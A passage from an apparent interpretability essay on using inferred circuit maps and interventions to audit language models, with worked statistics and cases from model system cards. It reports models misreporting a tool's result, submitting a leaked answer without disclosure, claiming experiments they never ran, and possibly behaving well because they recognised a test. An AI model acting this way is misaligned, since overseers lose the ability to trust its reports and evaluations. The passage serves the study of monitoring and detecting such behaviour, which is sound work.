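A single ablation or patch is still not reliable ground truth, as the 0.28 for exact patching shows. To test a link on an observational map, a researcher could use path patching in both directions, draw the replacement activations from several other prompts, and repeat the test with likely backup heads removed. Running the same tests on randomly chosen pairs of heads would show how large an effect to expect by chance. A link that has no effect in any of these tests is probably not part of a route that matters for those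 prompts, but a link that fails only one test may still be real.

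## What an overseer could do with an inferred map

An overseer could use an inferred map without trusting all of it, though which errors are acceptable depends heavily on the use. Researchers can test any single link with path patching, so even a map full of errors might show them where to look. An overseer could also compare maps of two versions of a model to see whether information takes new routes, or cite a map in a safety audit as evidence that a model did or did not use certain information.

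### Choosing what to test

When an overseer uses an inferred map only to choose which links to test, false links waste time but do little other harm, because the tests should rule out most of them. Missed links matter more because nobody will test them.

The modest model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers. Suppose 500 of these pairs have a real link, and a statistical test finds 80 per cent of real links with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Then:

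real links found = 0.80 × 500 = 400

false links = 0.05 × 507,404 ≈ 25,370

share of reported links that are real = 400 ÷ 25,770 ≈ 1.6%

More than 98 of every 100 links on such a map are false, so it is too inaccurate to serve as a description of the model. It is more useful as a list of candidate links, because a pair from the map would be about 16 times as likely to be linked as a pair chosen at random, which has about a 0.1 per cent chance.

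A stricter threshold removes false links but also loses real ones. The table assumes that the scores of linked and unlinked pairs follow bell curves of equal width. The last two columns show what remains after testing every reported link with an intervention, assuming the test confirms 90 per cent of real links and 1 per cent of false ones.

| False-positive rate | Real links found | False links | Share real | Real links after follow-up | Share real after follow-up |
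|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 25,370 | 1.6% | 360 | 59% |
| 1% | 282 | 5,074 | 5.3% | 254 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 137 | 507 | 21% | 123 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 54 | 51 | 52% | 49 | 99% |

The loosest threshold keeps the most real links but requires 25,770 interventions, compared with 644 at a rate of 0.1 per cent. A second intervention would remove more false links only if its errors had different causes from those of the first. This is a reason to change the replacement value rather than repeat the same patch.

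*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions two standard statistical corrections that are stricter still. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent among all the tests and would find about 2 of the 500 real links here. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false links among those reported. With a limit of 10 per cent, it would find about 8.

More data would help greatly with random errors, but it would not remove the effect of a common driver, and the text drives nearly every component. If all the errors were random, a test with four times as many texts would find about 447 real links and only 51 false ones at a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. But if common drivers made 2 per cent of the unlinked pairs look connected, the larger sample would add about 10,000 false links, and only 4 per cent of the links in the map would be real.

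Shared inputs also make the tests dependent on one another, because a peculiarity of the texts can affect thousands of scores together. If the unlinked pairs gave independent results, the number of false links at the 5 per cent rate would usually be within about 300 of the expected 25,370. If the pairs passed or failed together in blocks of 1,000, the number could easily be 10,000 higher or lower.

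### The cost of recording and of intervening

Neuroscientists rely on observation mainly because they can rarely intervene in a brain with much precision. The worm atlas required 113 animals and covered only two thirds of the neuron pairs in the head. But a researcher can repeat an intervention on a transformer as often as necessary, using the same text each time, and the network is unchanged afterwards.

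Testing every pair also takes fewer runs than there are pairs. The path-patching run that measures head A's direct influence on head B can also record what every other later head would compute, because the run doesn't pass any of these new values forward. One run for each of the 992 heads before the last layer therefore measures the direct influence in all 507,904 pairs on one prompt. On hardware that does 100 runs a second on short prompts, testing every pair on 100 prompts would take less than 17 minutes.

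Testing whether each influence also changes the answer takes another run per pair, or nearly six days for 100 prompts at the same speed. The direct influences already provide a shortlist of pairs to test, and attribution patching can provide another from gradients. To help at this stage, an observational map would have to choose better candidates than these.

If each head's output consists of 128 two-byte numbers, recording the modest model's head outputs during a 1,000-token answer takes about 262 megabytes, while the text takes a few kilobytes. A researcher who keeps only the text can run it through the model again to recover the activations, and can intervene during that run.

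Observation remains useful when an auditor receives recordings but cannot run the model, or when a developer has too many transcripts to investigate each one. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a way to screen large numbers of transcripts. The company chose learned features that stood for concepts such as deception and unsafe behavior, and periodically sampled transcripts from training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. A pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

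This design accepts many false alarms. By definition, each feature would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary transcripts. The later stages make that tolerable, much as follow-up interventions would make false links tolerable in an inferred map.

Anthropic also tested features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to strengthen it, or subtracting it to weaken it. Representations of positive emotions were more active before destructive actions, and strengthening them made such actions more likely, which was consistent with the recordings. But steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" had effects that the recordings alone would not have revealed. The feature was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials, but strengthening it suppressed the search, often because the model refused to continue. Weakening it also reduced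 the search, because the model kept to ordinary methods.

### Comparing two versions of a model

An overseer who compares two versions of a model can tolerate errors that affect both maps equally. For example, if a common driver creates the same false link in both maps, the link does not look like a change. The comparison requires running both versions on the same texts, matching their components and estimating how much maps differ when nothing important has changed. Components match fairly well if the developer trained the new version from the old one's weights. If the developer trained it from scratch, head 5 of layer 10 in one model has no natural counterpart in the other.

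Using different texts for the two maps adds random differences between them. If each map came from a separate sample and had a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 9.5 per cent of the unlinked pairs would appear on one map but not the other. That is about 48,000 false changes, even if the two versions were identical. Mapping one version twice would show how many changes to expect by chance. A real change in a score could also have a harmless cause, such as a head's output varying more than before on the same texts.

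Anthropic's published comparisons use features rather than routes. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes how Anthropic manually inspected the features whose activity changed most between training checkpoints. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in tests of whether the model could admit to not knowing an answer, which fits the purpose of that training. Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern.

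An earlier comparison did find a change. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that features related to fake or fictional content grew more active during training when the model faced scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. The model might therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. In 100 such scenarios it took no harmful actions. Researchers then suppressed these features and other related directions one at a time. The rate of harmful actions stayed at zero for some and reached 8 or 9 per cent for the most effective, while suppressing ten random features produced none. In a different set of scenarios, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whichever direction was suppressed. The change had pointed to something that affected the model's behaviour, but only in some situations.

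The random features were an important control. When Anthropic ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing random features also increased bad behavior in automated audits, though less than suppressing the chosen features did. Some of the effect therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of which features were suppressed.

Working backwards from a change in behavior to its internal cause is harder. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview and had difficulty attributing changes in behavior to particular representations, because a feature's effect on behavior often changed during training too. The company also found no clear relation between a feature's effect and how much its activity had shifted. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better. A changed map would therefore be a good reason to investigate a new version, but it would not explain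 well how that version differs.

### Showing that a model used some information

When an auditor claims that a model used certain information to reach an answer, the evidence has to hold for that particular answer. Missing other routes does not undermine the claim, but a false link would make it wrong. After the loosest test and a follow-up, only 59 per cent of the links left on the map would be real, so the auditor would need further checks before relying on any one of them.

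The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains an example of tracing used this way. In a test, a software tool returned the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic's researchers investigated whether the model had intended to mislead.

Anthropic's researchers computed an attribution graph with two competing routes. One led from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, which determined the model's answer, led from a feature for numbers ending in 91 that had become active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had drawn on its own earlier calculation rather than deciding to deceive.

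Deception features were active after the model had written 491. In a transformer, activity at a later token cannot influence an earlier token, so this activity did not cause the false report. A map of which features are active in the same transcripts would still have linked deception to the answer. The later activity still matters because it suggests the model represented its statement as misleading at that point.

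The graph describes a replacement model, and the published account includes no intervention to confirm the two routes in the original model. A simple check would be to change the tool's result to another wrong number. If the model still output 491, its answer would not depend on which wrong number the tool returned.

Feature labels are another source of error. Anthropic found that a "fraud/deception" feature in Claude Opus 4.5 was active during harmless role-play, including customer service practice. A confirmed link from that feature to an answer would not by itself show that the answer was deceptive.

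An auditor can often test whether a model used a piece of information by changing the input. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task in a database search and submitted it without disclosing the leak. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active when the answer appeared, which showed that the model had registered the leak, and its written reasoning left little doubt that it used the number. Where no such reasoning exists, an auditor could replace the leaked number with another and see whether the submitted answer changes to match. This works only for information in the input, because what a model learned in training is harder to edit.

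Anthropic has since put more effort into translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that the outputs of the company's earlier tools, including attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves". The new method trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The Claude Mythos 5.1 *System Card* (2026) reports that a Claude-based investigator used this method on transcripts already flagged as concerning, and that people reviewed the results. The card's section on model internals describes no attribution graphs.

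In one transcript, the model wrote that a strategy had won "in my runs", though it had run nothing. According to text descriptions of its activations at that point, it was inventing the experiment. The descriptions are evidence that this information was present in the network, but they don't show the route it took. Anthropic had also warned in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that such descriptions can contain invented details.

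### Showing that a model did not use it

A claim that a model did not use certain information is much harder to support, because a single missed route makes the claim false. The test that finds 80 per cent of real links misses 100 of the 500. If a route has four links and the test finds each independently, it finds the whole route only 41 per cent of the time. Redundancy or conditioning on too much of the residual stream can also reduce a real link's score to zero, however many texts the researcher uses.

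Routes that a model uses only on rare inputs are especially easy to miss. Suppose head X influences head Y with a strength of 0.5, as in the earlier linear example, but only on one text in 1,000. On those texts, Granger causality would be 0.223. A regression on all the texts fits a single average strength of 0.0005, and the score falls to 0.00000025 because it depends on the square of that strength. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a test would need about 25 texts to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the link if it were active on all of them, and about 25 million if it were active on only one in 1,000.

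A researcher can reduce this problem by making separate maps for different kinds of text, or by using the highest score on any text instead of the average, as Anthropic does when it screens features. Neither approach helps if the sample contains no text that activates the route.

Intervention gives better evidence, but it can be expensive. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 relied on information hidden in the wording of its written reasoning, such as a choice between bullets and numbers. Researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning from 11,000 mathematics transcripts, which should have erased most such information. They then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so whatever the paraphrasing removed had contributed little.

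This is a stronger argument than the absence of a link, because the researchers removed the information and measured the result. But it applies only to mathematics and only to information that the paraphrasing removed. Because the experiment was resource-intensive, Anthropic ran it on a version of the model saved before training ended and assumed the final version would behave similarly.

An auditor could make a negative claim more precise by stating which inputs the tests covered and how small an effect they could detect. For instance, if removing the information changed none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that removing it changes fewer than about one answer in 1,000 on prompts of that kind. Behavioral tests have the same limit. After three days of testing Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute reported no attempts to sabotage safety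 research, but cautioned that its tests might miss behavior that is extremely rare or occurs only after a particular trigger.
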